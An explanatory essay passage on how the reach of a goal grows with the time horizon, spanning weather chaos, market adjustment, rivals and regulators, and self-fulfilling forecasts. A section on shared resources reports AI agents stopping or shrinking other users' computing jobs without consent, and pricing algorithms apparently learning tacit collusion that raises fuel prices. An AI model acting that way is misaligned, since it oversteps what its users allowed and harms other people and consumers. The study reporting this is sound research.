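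The adjusted starts cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in each of the 732 cases. The typical size of the error therefore fell by a little over 60%. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in observations of the atmosphere. Longer windows needed finer adjustments, and beyond 14 days these were too fine for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Vonich and Hakim reran 61 of the cases with more precise numbers and a window of 32 days. For the variable that the model predicts best, the forecasts met the usual standard for a useful forecast up to 27.5 days, and they still resembled the real weather to a statistically significant degree at 33 days.

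Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting state required knowing the following month's weather. Most of each adjustment also seems to be specific to its own day. When Vonich and Hakim averaged the adjustments over all 732 cases and added the average to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2% over a 30-day forecast.

Part of the gain also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted initial conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some of its forecasts got worse. They list technical reasons why Pangu-Weather could use only some of the information, but they also accept that the adjustments combine better data about the atmosphere with corrections specific to GraphCast.

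They also draw a more ambitious conclusion about the atmosphere, that small motions may affect large ones only weakly. If fast-growing errors in small eddies ruined every forecast within about two weeks, no starting state should do well for a month. They found many that do, judged against real weather instead of another run of the same model. The method does more than write the outcome into the starting state, because the numbers it can adjust amount to only about 1.6% of those in the 32-day record it has to match. But the result doesn't show that the real atmosphere, started from the adjusted state, would have done what GraphCast did.

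### What the AI models leave out

This doubt arises because weather models like GraphCast have no real butterfly effect. Palmer describes an experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who cut the initial difference between two forecasts to a thousandth of its usual size. In physics-based models the difference grew explosively, as Lorenz's 1969 account implies, but in Pangu-Weather it didn't.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the difference to the training data. The records describe the atmosphere on a fairly coarse grid at intervals of an hour or more, so they leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. To test this explanation, the researchers trained twelve neural networks of the same design on more or less detailed records of an artificial system. The system has 8 slow variables, which stand for broad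 weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for things like clouds. The networks trained on every variable at the finest time step reproduced the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on only the slow variables at coarse intervals.

The four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, showed the same pattern. As the step shortened, tiny errors grew more like they do in physics-based models, and the range of useful forecasts dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. These results are less clean than the evidence from the artificial system, because a model with a one-hour step reuses its own output as input 24 times per forecast day, so its errors have more chances to accumulate.

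The coarse models are still chaotic, and small errors in them grow exponentially, but at a steady pace, without the burst that comes from the smallest motions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models learn the average effect of clouds and eddies on large patterns without following each cloud, and so avoid the errors that following it brings. Like Zhang and colleagues' learners, the models do better by ignoring things that the outcome depends on.

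This leaves Vonich and Hakim's conclusion about the atmosphere uncertain. GraphCast may have forecast skillfully for a month because the atmosphere's broad patterns are predictable for that long, or because the model lacks the worst source of error and starting conditions adjusted in hindsight make up for its absence. Running those starting conditions in a detailed physics-based model would help distinguish these explanations, and Vonich and Hakim name this as a next step.

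### Planning with a butterfly

Whichever is right, chaos widens possible dependence, because almost anything in the atmosphere today may alter the weather next month, and it makes much of that dependence material. But it destroys usable dependence, because nobody can foresee which way the weather will change.

The forecast formula shows why these go together. Suppose someone gives the atmosphere a deliberate push of size a, measured on the same scale as the initial error e, and that the push and the error grow at the same rate. The effect of the push becomes material when it reaches the tolerance E, after D × log₂(E ÷ a) days. The forecast fails when the error reaches E, after D × log₂(E ÷ e) days. So the effect is both material and foreseeable only if a is larger than e, and then only for D × log₂(a ÷ e) days. With a doubling time of five days and a forecast range of 14, a push twice the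 size of the error has a material and foreseeable effect between day 9 and day 14.

A butterfly's effect is far below this threshold, since e includes the effects of every other butterfly and every gust, chimney and passing lorry that nobody measured. The butterfly's flap is as likely to prevent a given storm as to cause it. Someone who wants dry weather for a wedding in six weeks therefore has a goal with an enormous causal footprint, but can do almost nothing beyond preparing for rain, for example by hiring a tent.

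Better measurement can reduce e, which makes smaller pushes usable and the forecast last longer. Each halving of the error adds only one doubling time to the forecast, and if Lorenz was right in 1969, the gain eventually stops.

Foresight can be useful even without control, as it is for the petrol station owner who fixes fuel costs in advance. Forecasting centres now run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and when the results stay close together, they know that the weather is more predictable than usual. Palmer reports that relief agencies choose a threshold probability in advance and send food, medicine and shelter before an extreme event if its forecast probability crosses that threshold.

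Some weather is also an exception to the general rule because fixed features of the place produce it. On a calm, sunny day, the land heats up faster than the sea, so warm air rises over the land and cooler air blows in from the water. This sea breeze depends mainly on the coastline, the terrain and the height of the sun, which can all be known years in advance. Adamov and colleagues give sea breezes and summer storms over mountains as examples of weather that global models are too coarse to capture. To forecast them better, it helps to look at a small area in finer detail rather than gather data from a wider one.

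Even so, nobody can say whether a particular Saturday next month will be calm and sunny enough for a breeze. How often a breeze blows over a whole summer is much easier to predict, just as climate is easier to predict than weather. Someone choosing which side of a harbour to build a restaurant terrace on can count on regular breezes for decades, but not on a breeze on opening night.

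## Market adjustment in the short run and the long run

A restaurant owner can rely on sea breezes for decades because the coastline doesn't react, whereas markets do react, but slowly. When petrol prices rise, drivers first combine a few errands, and years later some buy a different car or move closer to work. The effect on a petrol station grows over time because people need time to change what they do, a reason unrelated to chaos.

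### Marshall's fish market

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall classified price problems by what has time to change, using fish as an example. Over a single day, the price depends on how many fish have already been caught and how many people want them, and the cost of catching fish has no perceptible influence. Over a year or two, people can get more out of existing boats and crews. Marshall imagines a cattle disease that makes meat scarce, so old boats return to sea and sailors stay home to fish instead of signing on with a ship. Over longer periods, people can also build boats, train crews, and open or close fishing businesses. Textbooks now usually treat the number of firms as fixed in the short run and free to change in the long run. Marshall's last class covers changes in knowledge, population and capital from one generation to the next.

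For each class, Marshall sets aside causes that are too quick or too slow. For the meat shortage, he ignores the weather because good and bad days at sea soon cancel out. He also ignores changes in how many people grow up as seafarers because these take longer than the shortage lasts. A longer horizon therefore removes some material causes as it adds others, just as the card reader dropped off the petrol station's list.

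An effect can even reverse over time. In the first year or two, higher demand for fish raises the price, because catching more fish requires higher wages and worse boats. After a generation, if the sea still holds plenty of fish, boatbuilders and netmakers produce at a larger scale and lower cost, and the price may end up lower than it was before demand rose. Whether other people's demand for fish helps or hinders someone who wants cheap fish can therefore depend on whether they want it next year or in thirty years.

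In a note, Marshall traces the causes further back. If everything had time to adjust, that would include whatever makes the boats, whatever makes those things, and so on. The petrol station's footprint came from tracing arrows in the same way. Marshall thought it reasonable to ignore indirect influences over short periods, but dangerous over a generation, because they may build up.

### Why later responses tend to be larger

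An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing divided by the percentage change in another that caused it. If a 10% rise in the price of petrol cuts sales by 6%, the price elasticity of demand is −0.6.

Paul Samuelson named a principle about how elasticities change with time after the chemist Henry Le Chatelier. As Milgrom and Roberts (1996) summarise it in *The LeChatelier Principle*, compensated demand responds more strongly to a good's own price in the long run than in the short run, starting from a long-run equilibrium in which buyers have fully adjusted to the old price. Compensated demand assumes that buyers can still achieve what they achieved before the price change, so the response consists only of switching to other ways of doing it.

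A haulage firm with a fixed amount of freight to move shows why this is true. Let S be the lowest cost of moving the freight with the firm's present lorries, and L the lowest cost when it can also change its lorries. Both depend on the price of fuel.

1. L is never more than S, because the firm could always keep the lorries it has.
2. At the old fuel price the firm already has the best lorries for the job, so S and L are equal.
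3. The difference S − L is therefore at its minimum at the old price, and can only stay level or rise as fuel becomes dearer.
4. If fuel goes up by a penny a litre, the firm's cost goes up by a penny for each litre it uses. The rate at which S or L rises is therefore the amount of fuel used in each case.
5. Just above the old price, S rises at least as fast as L, so the firm uses at least as much fuel with its present lorries as it would after changing them.

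The proof works only for small price changes. Suppose a courier earns £100 a day and burns 20 litres of fuel at £2 a litre, for a profit of £60. A leased hybrid van would burn 10 litres but cost £30 a day, leaving £50, so the courier keeps the old van. If the price triples to £6, the old van would lose £20 a day, so the courier stops work and buys no fuel. Once a hybrid is available to lease, the courier can make £10 a day with it and goes back to work, buying 10 litres a day. Fuel use therefore falls by 20 litres in the short run but only 10 in the long run. According to *The Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996), a version of the principle for changes of any size doesn't always hold, but a version about averages holds under weak conditions.

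Milgrom and Roberts extended the principle to large price changes and to ordinary, uncompensated demand. Their extension requires a buyer's choices to reinforce one another. If higher fuel prices lead the haulage firm to replace its lorries, the new lorries must reduce its fuel use further. The courier's case does not meet this condition because its new van had the opposite effect.

Milgrom and Roberts assume that in the short run a buyer can't change some things at all and can change the rest for free. In *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) allow almost any cost of adjustment, as long as it never costs more to move a choice closer to where it started. A restaurant chain that can swap printed menus between branches for free, but has to pay to print new ones, would break this rule. Dekel, Quah and Sinander also prove that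 a series of decision-makers who each care only about their own period will adjust in the same direction as one who looks far ahead, though perhaps more slowly. For example, a haulage firm would still move towards efficient lorries if each of its managers stayed for only a year.

A planner can use this dependence more easily than a butterfly's effect on the weather, because when the conditions of the principle hold, the planner knows which way buyers will move and that they will move at least as far in the long run as in the short run.

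### A petrol station over fifteen years

Suppose a new tax raises the price of petrol by 10% at every station. (If only one station raised its price, drivers would switch to other stations the same day, and the elasticity would be much larger.) If the long-run elasticity is −0.6, sales eventually fall by about 6%. If 10% of the remaining fall happens each year, the total fall after n years is 6% × (1 − 0.9^n).

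| Years after the rise | Share of full response | Fall in volume | What has had time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6% | Driving habits, such as speed and the number of errands per trip |
| 5 | 41% | 2.5% | Car purchases as well |
| 15 | 79% | 4.8% | Where people live and work as well |

If the owner's tolerance is 2% of volume, the tax has no material effect on next year's sales but becomes material in the fourth year. The figures are illustrative, and the model is crude. It uses one rate of adjustment for everything, whereas people can change how they drive within weeks but may take decades to move house. It also holds everything else constant, although the spread of electric cars could easily change sales by more than 4.8% over fifteen years.

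### Measured responses to prices

Household electricity use shows the same pattern. In *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020) studied an Illinois law that let communities choose a new electricity supplier for their residents by referendum. They compared each of 289 communities that switched with the five non-switching communities whose past electricity use was most similar. Households in communities that switched were still billed by the same utility, so little changed for them except the price. By the end of the first year, their price was about 24% lower than in the comparison communities, and they were using 6.1% more electricity.

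The elasticity was −0.09 in the first six months and −0.27 two years later. These figures mix responses to several price changes, because the original utility also cut its price during the period. A model that separates the responses also gives −0.09 in the first six months, but −0.21 after about two years. Extrapolating the model beyond the data gives −0.32 in the fifth year and −0.35 in the tenth, with a wide margin of error (−0.24 to −0.62 in the tenth year).

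The petrol station's −0.6 is near the edge of that margin and within the range of −0.3 to −1.1 that earlier studies found for electricity in the long run. But adjustment of 10% a year looks slow, because over 90% of the long-run response in the electricity model comes in the first five years. Petrol demand may adjust more slowly because cars cost more to replace than small appliances such as kettles.

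Deryugina and colleagues estimate that replacing appliances can't fully explain the growth in the response, because households would have had to replace 20–40% of them within two years, when the usual figure is 5–20%. Changing habits and slowly noticing the new price probably mattered too. Electricity use rose slightly after the referendums but before prices fell. The petrol station model assumes that drivers respond only after the price has changed, and Deryugina and colleagues warn that estimates based on this common assumption could be biased.

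The difference between horizons is large enough to matter for policy. Deryugina and colleagues calculate the carbon dioxide tax needed to cut Illinois's electricity emissions by 1%, if the whole cut came from lower consumption. Under one assumption about supply, the tax is about $32 a ton using the six-month elasticity but $14 using the two-year one. A government that judged the tax after six months might conclude that it was too low, even if it was on course to cut emissions by more than 1%.

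International trade takes longer to adjust. It is also harder to study, because governments may raise tariffs in response to a surge in imports, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. To address this, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, use a World Trade Organization rule that requires each member to charge all other members the same tariff, except those with which it has a special trade agreement. A country may change a tariff because of its largest suppliers, but the change also affects minor exporters that did not influence the decision. Boehm and colleagues compared these exporters with countries whose trade agreements exempted them from the change, using data on 183 economies from 1995 to 2018.

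The elasticity was −0.76 one year after a tariff change and −2.12 after ten years. It grew less smoothly than in the petrol station model, jumping from −1.30 after six years to −2.06 after seven and then staying close to −2. Differences between products also grew. Across 11 broad groups, elasticities ranged from about −0.5 to −1.5 after one year and from −0.75 to −5 in the long run. Textiles and leather goods were among the most responsive and precision instruments among the least. The average is a fair guide for an exporter planning a year ahead, but the type of product matters much more over ten years.

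Boehm and colleagues deliberately measure only part of the effect. Their method removes anything that affects all suppliers of a product in the importing country equally, such as a fall in consumer spending. The total response over ten years could therefore be larger or smaller than they estimate.

### A shock passing along supply chains

Elasticities measure how much buyers respond, but effects also travel from firm to firm through supply chains, as in the networks of agents discussed earlier. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit north-east Japan, where the four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects using a credit agency's records of which firms bought from which, starting with about 750,000 firms. They excluded firms based in those four prefectures and compared sales growth over the following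 year between firms within four supply links of the disaster area and firms further away.

| Links from a firm in the disaster area | Lower growth among customers | Lower growth among suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

On average, the effect shrank by about a fifth per link among customers and a third per link among suppliers. That is slow for a network in which hardly any firm was more than five links from the disaster area. Some of the affected firms may have had factories in the disaster area, and when Carvalho and colleagues looked only at single-site firms, the effect on direct customers and suppliers fell to 2.3 points. Power cuts don't explain the pattern, since it also appeared in western Japan, which has a largely separate grid and had no shortages.

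Carvalho and colleagues use a model to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year. Growth had averaged 0.6% in the previous decade. When they remove the links between firms inside and outside the disaster area from the model, the estimated reduction is 0.21 points.

This shock had its largest effect at first. National industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011, but within a year it was growing at its earlier rate. A factory that loses a supplier may have to stop work the next week, but with a year to adjust, it can look for another supplier or wait for repairs. The Le Chatelier principle helps explain this, because the more firms can adjust to the loss of a supplier, the less that loss affects their output.

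### When adjustment narrows the footprint

In some markets, a change in demand affects the price only until supply has fully adjusted. Marshall considers goods whose cost per unit is the same however many are made. Suppose that a hundred workshops produce 10,000 wooden pallets a week at a cost of £8 each, including a normal return for the owners, and that anyone can open another workshop with the same costs. A boom then raises the number of pallets that buyers want at £8 to 12,000. For each pound added to the price, buyers want 500 fewer and the existing workshops make 1,500 more, so the price settles at £9, with 11,500 pallets sold. At £9 a new workshop earns more than a normal return, so people open more until there are 120. The workshops then make 12,000 pallets a week and the price is back to £8.

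The price of pallets in three months therefore depends on demand, but the price in ten years depends only on costs, such as timber and wages. Demand is still in the ten-year footprint in the sense of possible dependence. However, a rise in demand both raises the price directly and lowers it by attracting new workshops, and in the long run the two effects cancel out.

The complete disappearance of demand's effect on price in the long run depends on competition, free entry and constant costs. If a larger pallet industry drove up the price of timber, demand would affect the price of pallets even in the long run. The price of fish in Marshall's example would rise for the same reason if the boats had to go further out to sea to meet demand. More generally, Marshall claimed that costs matter more to prices, and demand less, over longer periods.

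Deryugina and colleagues find a milder form of the same effect when they calculate what share of an electricity tax households would bear under the two elasticities. If supply responds weakly to price, households would bear 85% of the tax with the six-month elasticity and 65% with the two-year one, so their flexibility matters a lot. If supply responds ten times as strongly, they would bear 98% and 95%. With constant costs, they would bear the whole tax however they behaved.

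Whether a longer horizon widens the footprint therefore depends on what the goal is about. Someone who wants cheap pallets in ten years can ignore other buyers and watch the price of timber, but someone who wants to sell timber to the pallet makers has to watch demand at every horizon, because the number of pallets sold stays higher after the price has come back down. The same is true of an exporter who cares about sales volume or a government that wants to cut electricity use, since the effects on export volumes and electricity use keep growing for years.

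Extra profit can be temporary or lasting, depending on whether competitors can enter the market. A pallet workshop earns extra profit during the boom, but new workshops eventually compete it away, so its profit in ten years doesn't depend on the boom. A petrol station on the only suitable site beside a busy road can keep its extra profit because nobody can open another one there. Its profit in ten years still depends on how many people drive past and whether the council allows a rival to build nearby, so its owner, unlike the pallet maker, has a reason to keep attending planning meetings.

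## How rivals, regulators and adversaries respond

Drivers who buy smaller cars because of a fuel tax are reacting to the price, not to the petrol station owner. A rival across the road, by contrast, has a goal that conflicts with the owner's, watches what the owner does, and can plan for the owner's likely next move. Such people respond to a whole policy (a rule for acting) as well as to single actions.

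The *response lag* is the time between an action and the first response that could change the outcome. A rival can match a price within minutes, a council may take a year over a planning application, and a parliament may take several years to change the law. If the evaluation horizon is shorter than the shortest of these lags, the owner can plan as if nobody will respond. As the horizon passes each lag, another responder becomes a material cause, so this part of the footprint grows in steps.

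The rule can fail when people expect an action and respond before it happens, as Illinois households did when they used slightly more electricity before their prices fell. It can also fail when responders shorten their lag, for example by buying software that tracks prices, because a horizon that was once short enough may become too long.

### Two stations and a price war

Economists use a repeated pricing game to study how the prospect of a response affects a choice made today. In the game, two identical fuel stations are the only ones on a road. Drivers buy from the cheaper one and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both stations charge a certain high price, together they earn M per round above their costs. Each plans to charge that price until the other undercuts it, then sell at cost forever. The discount factor for one round is δ.

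1. If both hold the price, each earns M/2 every round, worth M/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/(2(1−δ)).
2. If one undercuts by a penny, it earns almost M this round and nothing afterwards.
3. Holding is at least as good if M/(2(1−δ)) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

A manager who cares only about today's takings has a δ of zero and undercuts. A longer horizon adds tomorrow's reply to the price that the station sets today, and the owner can use this dependence because the reply is easy to foresee. (Drivers pay for it. Economists call the result *tacit collusion*, since the stations never need to speak to each other.)

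If the rival takes several rounds to notice, the undercutter earns M in each one, and the condition applies to the discount factor over the whole lag. With N equal stations, each gets only 1/N of the market by holding its price, so the threshold rises to (N−1)/N.

| Equal stations | Smallest discount factor over the lag | Longest lag if next year's profit counts for 0.9 of this year's |
|---|---|---|
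| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 year |
| 50 | 0.98 | 10 weeks |

Two stations with ordinary patience could therefore hold a high price even if each took years to notice a cut. Other things are more likely to stop them, such as the chance that the market will disappear, perhaps because a bypass takes the traffic away. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) shows that if the market ends after each round with probability α, the threshold discount factor for two sellers becomes 1/(2(1−α)). If α is at least one half, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

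A known final day also changes the result, however far off it is. On that day neither station fears retaliation, so both undercut. On the day before, both know this will happen whatever they do, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. In theory, the rival's reply affects today's price only if the horizon is open-ended, and two managers who will both leave in ten years compete as hard today as two who will leave tonight. Real people don't reason this strictly. In experiments by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in the 1980s, experienced players of a similar game usually cooperated until shortly before the end.

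Meeting the threshold means only that a high price can last. Selling at cost in every round is also stable, whatever the discount factor δ. In standard theory, it makes no difference how far δ lies above the threshold, but Bruttel found in experiments with pairs of sellers that collusion was less likely when the threshold was higher.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations there have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since 2013, so the price record is almost complete, but it doesn't show who bought the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred this from sudden shifts in how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the price changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station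 as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted most sharply within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having a better manager. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether a station would adopt it from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted it. They reasoned that a head office's decision to support the software has little to do with one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised the average margin (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%.

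The rise depended on whether rivals also adopted. Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no measurable gain. In places with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, if both did. That rise began only about a year after both had adopted. Over the same period, stations in these pairs became more likely to immediately answer a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the other station always follows.

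The stations reply to a price cut within minutes, but the change in how they reply to each other took about a year. An owner who tried the software for six months, or a regulator who studied the market for that long, would have seen no effect on margins.

The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a revised analysis that used four markers instead of three and identified about 20% of stations as adopters. It found that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted. In a webinar hosted by MSI (2024), Ershov gave 30% for those markets. The published paper, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), keeps the central finding that margins in markets of two or three stations rise only if every station adopts.

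Learned collusion isn't the only possible explanation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models online retailers and shows that simple programs that respond automatically to rivals' prices can raise prices even when sellers compete. Clark and Ershov also point out that if neighbouring stations used the same program, it could act as a go-between, but no one outside the companies knows whether they did. However, the delay of a year fits learning better than it fits a fixed rule, which should raise prices from the first week.

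### A regulator responds, and the stations respond to the regulator

By early 2026, German stations were changing their prices about 20 times a day. When the Iran War began on 28 February, the price of oil jumped and some pump prices rose by more than crude did. Four weeks later the Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), which lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. The Bundestag justified the rule by the jump in prices and the cartel office's concern about how often they changed, not by the research on pricing software.

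The stations adapted within days of the rule taking effect on 1 April. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after. Margins on petrol rose by 5–6 cents a litre, peaking at about 8 cents in the first week, while margins on diesel showed no clear change. Prices were lowest in the morning and highest just after noon, so drivers could tell when to fill up, but those who couldn't wait paid more. Jung and colleagues suggest that predictable prices may also make it easier for stations to coordinate tacitly.

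Their evidence is preliminary. The rule applied to every station at once, leaving none for comparison, and Easter fell in the first week. The federal government's account is less clear-cut. According to the Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), an answer to questions from members of parliament, price changes fell from 20–22 a day to 6–7. The gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April and peaked again on 8 April, then fell to roughly its late-March level. The two accounts may use different wholesale prices. Jung and colleagues use prices from the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading hub, and the government didn't specify which it used.

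The next response took months. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that repealing the rule came up in September in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, because prices had not fallen as hoped. The law requires a review after one year.

The noon rule materially affected station owners' profits in 2026, but nobody in 2017 could have planned around it. A war that nobody had foreseen prompted the rule, and its form depended on what German politicians had noticed about fuel prices in the meantime. Once parliament had announced the rule, stations could plan around it, and apparently they did. Firms often can't plan around a regulator's response until late, when it becomes known all at once.

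### When past regularities stop holding

The economist Robert Lucas stated the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters assumed that next year's economy depends on this year's economy, government policy and chance, through a formula whose numbers they could estimate from past data. They compared two policies by putting each into the same formula. But those numbers summarise decisions that people made in light of what they expected from policy. Under a new policy people expect different things and decide differently, so the numbers change. This argument is now known as the *Lucas critique*.

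One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. People spend according to the income they expect in the long run, so when their income rises they have to guess how much of the rise will last. Suppose they spend 90% of their expected long-run income and use a discount factor of 0.95. If lasting and temporary changes in income have typically been the same size, Lucas's formula implies that people spend 57p of an extra pound in the first year. Now suppose a government relies on this figure and hands out frequent one-off payments, until temporary changes are five times as large as lasting ones. Once people have learned the new pattern, they spend only 20p of an extra pound, even though their tastes haven't changed.

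Lucas expected this kind of learning to be slow in most cases, so he accepted that economists' forecasts for the next few months were good and getting better. But he denied that this success was any evidence about the effects of a policy kept up for years. Short-term forecasts can succeed because the old regularity still holds when the result comes in.

The error differs from the one that spoils weather forecasts. Better data on past spending would not have helped the government, whereas asking what people would come to expect would at least have told it which way the 57p would move. The critique doesn't say how far or how fast a regularity will shift, though, and some hardly shift at all because the people concerned have no reason to care about the policy. (People may also react to a forecast once someone publishes it.)

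### Resistance to methicillin

A response can depend on policy even when the responder has no goals or expectations. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so the more doctors prescribe it, the greater the advantage of resistance. British hospitals began to use methicillin around 1960 because many staphylococci had become resistant to penicillin. In January 1961 the bacteriologist Patricia Jevons reported three methicillin-resistant strains among more than 5,000 she had tested.

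| Years since introduction | Resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus* |
|---|---|
| About 1 | 3 strains among more than 5,000 |
| About 30 | About 2% of bloodstream infections in England and Wales |
| About 38 | About a third of bloodstream infections in England and Wales |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because the first covers strains sent to a reference laboratory and the others cover bloodstream infections. The response lag was about a year if measured to the first resistant strain, and about three decades if measured to a material effect on patients across the country. Anyone who knew what had happened to penicillin could have predicted that resistance would spread, but not when. Extrapolating from the first thirty years would have given a badly wrong figure for the next ten.

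Who is acting also affects whether the dependence is usable. A doctor who wants one patient to recover this week can ignore the prescription's effect on drug resistance. Even a doctor who cares about patients forty years from now can barely change the outcome alone. A health service that sets rules for every hospital can change it a good deal, so the same forty-year goal has a wider usable footprint for the service than for the doctor.

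### AI agents that share a resource

When AI agents work for different people, each agent's result may depend on what the others do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator agent serve everyone. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's full calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the separate agents could message one another.

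| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the first two rows, 100% is the value of the best possible plan. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time and whose displaced patient got a new one. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

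Agents sometimes came into conflict. With the computing budget, those built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those built on Opus 5 never did. Another AI model judged consent, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against people's. Runs with such interference usually achieved more overall, so it hurt the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk, but not always the group.

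Much of the shortfall came from inaction, and a purely strategic account of other agents would not explain these failures. As the teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but still booked the patient for a later day to avoid displacing someone else.

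Delayed responses explain another part. In the group orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the message was in view in only 47–67% of cases when it committed. The others' responses came too late to affect the result. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the check. An agent that finishes quickly can thus keep other people's responses out of its decision, to their detriment.

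These experiments show that a shared resource can make other agents matter even in a task as short as one night's work or one lunch order. They don't test whether longer horizons widen footprints, because Paliskara and colleagues did not vary the horizon.

### Strategies and contracts that limit responses

Sometimes a pursuer can choose a policy whose average result doesn't depend on how others respond. This is clearest in a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a guard can watch one of two warehouses each night, the first holding goods worth £3,000 and the second goods worth £1,000. A thief picks one warehouse each night and empties it if it is unguarded. If the guard chooses at random, with a three-in-four chance of watching the first warehouse, the thief expects to take a quarter of £3,000 from the first or three quarters of £1,000 from the second.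 Both come to £750, so the guard loses £750 a night on average whichever warehouse the thief chooses.

This is a *minimax* strategy, meaning one that makes the worst case as mild as possible. It works for one night or a thousand, and the thief gains nothing by studying the guard's habits, even for years. A longer horizon therefore doesn't require the guard to track more of the thief's plans. The footprint still includes the value of the goods and anything that changes the game, such as a third warehouse or a second thief. The guard also gives up the chance to exploit a careless opponent. If the thief always went to the second warehouse, a guard who always stood there would lose nothing.

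The method works less well for the petrol stations, because their interests partly coincide. A station can guarantee itself only zero profit, since its rival can always sell at cost. Holding a high price carries a small risk, but if both stations do so, each could earn M/2 a round. An owner who ignores the rival's responses therefore gives up the profit that depends on them.

Contracts can fix responses in advance. A station owner might sign a ten-year supply contract at the wholesale price plus 3p a litre, or pay the farmer next door to promise never to sell fuel. With the supply contract, the owner no longer has to forecast the supplier's markup, though the wholesale price can still change. The farmer's promise removes one possible rival. The owner now has to consider whether the supplier will still be in business in year eight and whether a court would enforce the farmer's promise. This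 is usually a good exchange because it replaces many possible responses with a few slower ones. An agreement between rival stations on the price itself would help them most, but competition law forbids it.

Rules can do the same for AI agents. In the software queue, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the same order of priority and appointed a lead agent, whose first message ruled out the last change in line. The teams then achieved 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did. But someone needed the authority to set that order, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may have it in shared workspaces that arise on their own.

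## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Rivals and regulators respond to what a petrol station owner does, but people also respond to predictions. Suppose an official forecast is that petrol sales will halve within fifteen years. Some owners will put off replacing their tanks, some banks will refuse them loans, and carmakers may drop petrol models sooner. With fewer stations, petrol cars become less convenient, which helps the forecast come true. A forecast that there will be too few chargers may instead prove wrong, because it attracts firms that build them.

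In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the pattern in which a false belief leads people to do things that make it true. He imagines a sound bank that fails within two days because depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Anyone who spread the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof. Merton calls a prediction that prevents itself from coming true a "suicidal prophecy". The term *performative prediction* now covers both kinds, and means a prediction whose publication or use changes the outcome it predicts.

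### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because the public reacts to forecasts. A forecaster who allows for that reaction has to publish a different number, the public reacts differently to that number, and so on. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, describes how this regress led people to doubt that correct public forecasts were possible.

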